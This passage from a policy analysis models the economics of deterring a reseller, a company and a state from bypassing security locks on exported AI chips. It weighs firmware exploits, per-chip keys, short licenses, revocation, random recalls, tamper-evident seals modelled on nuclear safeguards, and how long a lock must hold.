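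The estimated $11 million cost of developing a laboratory attack is enough to stop the reseller from developing one alone, but not from buying a finished attack from a specialist. For the company and the state, that cost is trivial. A firmware exploit that costs nothing to repeat would be worth using for all three.

Petrie's off-switch comes closer to deterring everyone. If an attacker had to bypass 10,000 blocks at six minutes each, the machine time would cost about $100,000 per chip, which is too close to the thresholds to be reassuring. But if each bypass also had a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruining the chip, only 37 percent of chips would survive. That would lower the most the company would pay per chip to $45,000 and the state's limit to $37,000. The reseller would do as well selling the chips locked. The risk of ruining chips could therefore matter as much as the cost of the lab work.

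### What changes the answer most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the per-chip cost that would then deter each attacker.

| Change | Reseller | Company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $110,000 | $90,000 |
| The Chinese price, the rent or the value of the run halves | $15,000 | $43,000 | $45,000 |
| The attack takes a year longer | $80,000 | $73,000 | $18,000 |
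| A 50 percent chance of losing the chips before they earn anything | $15,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |

The delay row assumes that the reseller's prices fall by a fifth at home and abroad, and that the company loses one of its three years of rent. It also assumes that the state's run loses four-fifths of its value, in line with the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training. In the last row, nobody can seize the state's chips.

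For the reseller, the Chinese price and the risk of seizure matter most. In the gray-market figures, the cost that would deter tampering rose from $55,000 per chip at June's price to about $269,000 at the full November asking price, and no chip designer could have predicted that years in advance. Governments have more control over the risk of seizure, but that risk deters tampering only if unlocking the chips makes seizure more likely, because a smuggler can lose locked chips too.

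The amount the company would pay to tamper with a chip is most sensitive to rent, but rents rose in 2026, and a defender can do little about them. Detection is more promising, although a 50 percent chance of confiscation still leaves the company willing to pay $55,000 per chip.

Delay matters most for the state. If the attack takes two years longer, the run is worth only $400 million to it, and a cost of $3,600 per chip is enough to deter tampering. This assumes the state wants a frontier model. A state that wants chips to run existing models, perhaps for surveillance or military planning, would lose much less by waiting.

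An attacker who has prepared a firmware exploit in advance avoids both the per-chip cost and the delay, so making the circuits harder to alter is of little use until the firmware is secure.

### What a defender can do without a stronger chip

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that honest users would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent in normal circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy a regulation and 20 percent with high-level support. On a $40,000 chip, that is $400 to $800, $2,000 and $8,000 respectively. Several measures cost far less than these amounts.

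Short licenses limit how long an exploit is useful, provided the exploit leaves the license check intact. FlexHEG's designers suggest that a chip might have to install a firmware update every three months or stop working. If the authority discovered the flaw in time for the next update to fix it, the company's exploit would be worth at most $9,100 per chip instead of $110,000.

Honest users would depend on the authority being available. O'Gara and colleagues note that smaller usage allowances mean more frequent renewals. Petrie suggests making each license last for days, which gives operators time to repair a broken connection. But in his design the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a data center recovering from a power cut would have to wait for new licenses. For a company renting out 10,000 B200s at $7 an hour each, every hour of waiting would cost $70,000. If the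 authority permanently lost its signing keys, every chip would stop for good, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places.

**Separate keys** make the attacker pay for key extraction on every chip instead of once. If 10,000 chips share a key that costs $120,000 to extract, the attacker pays $12 per chip. If every chip has its own key, the attacker pays $120,000 per chip, which is above all three thresholds in the examples. Users would hardly notice the difference, except that an owner who replaces a broken chip would need a new license.

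**Revocation** hurts a company whose customers or auditors expect valid reports from its chips. Its cost to honest users depends on how often the authority makes mistakes. If the authority wrongly revoked one key in 1,000 each year and took a week to correct each error, during which the chip couldn't be rented out, the owner of 10,000 B200s would lose about $12,000 a year in rent. An enclosure that wrongly disabled the same number of chips permanently would destroy $400,000 worth of hardware. Revocation would therefore cost honest users much less where either method would work.

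**Surprise inspections** raise the chance of detection. Avellar and Grunewald consider site visits effective but expensive, and the Bureau of Industry and Security is short of money and modern technology. They suggest that the bureau also pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. This would show that the chips were still in the country and let inspectors examine them somewhere the owner doesn't control.

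Suppose the bureau recalls 50 of the company's 10,000 B200s each year. If the company has altered all of them and a laboratory can spot only one altered chip in 20, the chance of catching at least one is still 92 percent. An honest owner who went without each recalled chip for a week would lose a total of $59,000 of its roughly $490 million in annual rent. The owner would also have to swap roughly twice as many chips, since about 45 in a fleet of 10,000 already need replacing each year at the failure rate Avellar and Grunewald cite. The bureau could lend replacements from a reserve.

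Random recalls need a reliable registry of who owns which chip. Rehman points out that the March version of the Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department keep records of each exported chip's location and user but doesn't require it to.

Inspectors also have to check more than serial numbers. The indictment of three men linked to Super Micro alleges that they showed inspectors non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and, for greater certainty, having a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically.

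Location checks could help decide which sites to visit. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the checks would cost less than $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The higher yearly figure is only about the price of 300 chips.

The risk of **losing future supply** also lowers what the company would pay to tamper with the chips it already has. Suppose it plans to buy 30,000 more chips and expects a profit of $20,000 on each, or $600 million in total. A 50 percent chance of losing that profit reduces what it would pay for tampering by a further $30,000 per chip it already has, from $55,000 to $25,000. Nvidia is creating three senior compliance and security positions that report to its chief executive, which suggests that it is preparing to police its customers more closely.

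This threat harms honest customers only if the supplier makes a mistake. A wrongly blacklisted cloud company could lose its business before it could clear its name, so the system would need a fast appeals process. The threat also does little to deter a reseller who buys through front companies, or a state that already can't buy the chips.

### Tamper evidence and nuclear seals

Tamper evidence can replace some physical resistance when the attacker has something to lose. The International Atomic Energy Agency's traditional metal seals are an example. Inspectors photograph random marks inside a small metal cap, then close the cap over the ends of a wire. They later send the cap back to headquarters and check the marks against the photograph. Anyone can cut the wire, but replacing the seal with an identical one is much harder.

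An enclosure around a chip could work similarly. An attacker might spend only $2,000 to open it, but would risk an inspector finding the damage.

The penalty still has to be large enough to deter tampering. Confiscation does little to deter the company in the example, because its locked chips are worthless to it, so it would lose only what it hoped to gain by tampering. Tampering would remain profitable until the chance of getting caught before earning anything reached 98 percent. If the company would also lose its $600 million in future profits, a 63 percent chance would be enough to deter it. Adding a $1 billion fine would lower the required chance to 40 percent.

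Nuclear inspectors supplement seals with cameras in tamper-evident housings, material accounts and environmental samples. Ansari notes that nuclear material is easier to detect than chips, since its radiation can reveal it at a border. A broken seal doesn't give the inspectors' agency any power to punish a country, because the agency operates with the consent of its members. Chips pose a further problem because a firmware attack may leave the enclosure intact.

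### Where tamper evidence fails

Tamper evidence is useless if no inspector sees it. Avellar and Grunewald write that the nuclear agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because its early inspections focused on particular facilities. AI chips could be easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the company's fleet would draw 20 megawatts. The reseller's 64 chips would draw about 0.13 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary building.

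Sales records help but have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. Epoch AI had located the facilities for just 15 percent of the total, though it searched only for large sites.

Evidence of tampering also has no effect if nobody can act on it, such as when a state tampers openly or a reseller has sold the chips and disappeared.

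Another advantage for the state in the example is that it needs the chips for only one run. Inspectors who came on one random day each year would have a 27 percent chance of arriving during a 100-day run. Even if their arrival always stopped the run and left the state with nothing, the state would still pay up to $65,000 per chip to tamper. Altering the chips in a laboratory would take time and give inspectors more opportunity to notice, but a firmware attack would not. Punishing the state afterward wouldn't undo the run, though it might deter another.

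Continuous monitoring could catch the run while there was still time to stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten propose keeping every AI chip in a monitored facility where the operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. They consider this technically reliable as a last resort, but leave aside questions of sovereignty. If the data center belongs to the state breaking the rules, that state's guards may control access to the switch.

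The remaining protection against such a state is a lock that takes long enough to break. Petrie and Aarne use Epoch AI's data to estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. A lock might therefore have to hold until almost four years after that launch to keep the older chips out of frontier training. It would need to hold longer to deter a company that wants to rent out the chips, since customers are still renewing contracts for H100s that are several years old.
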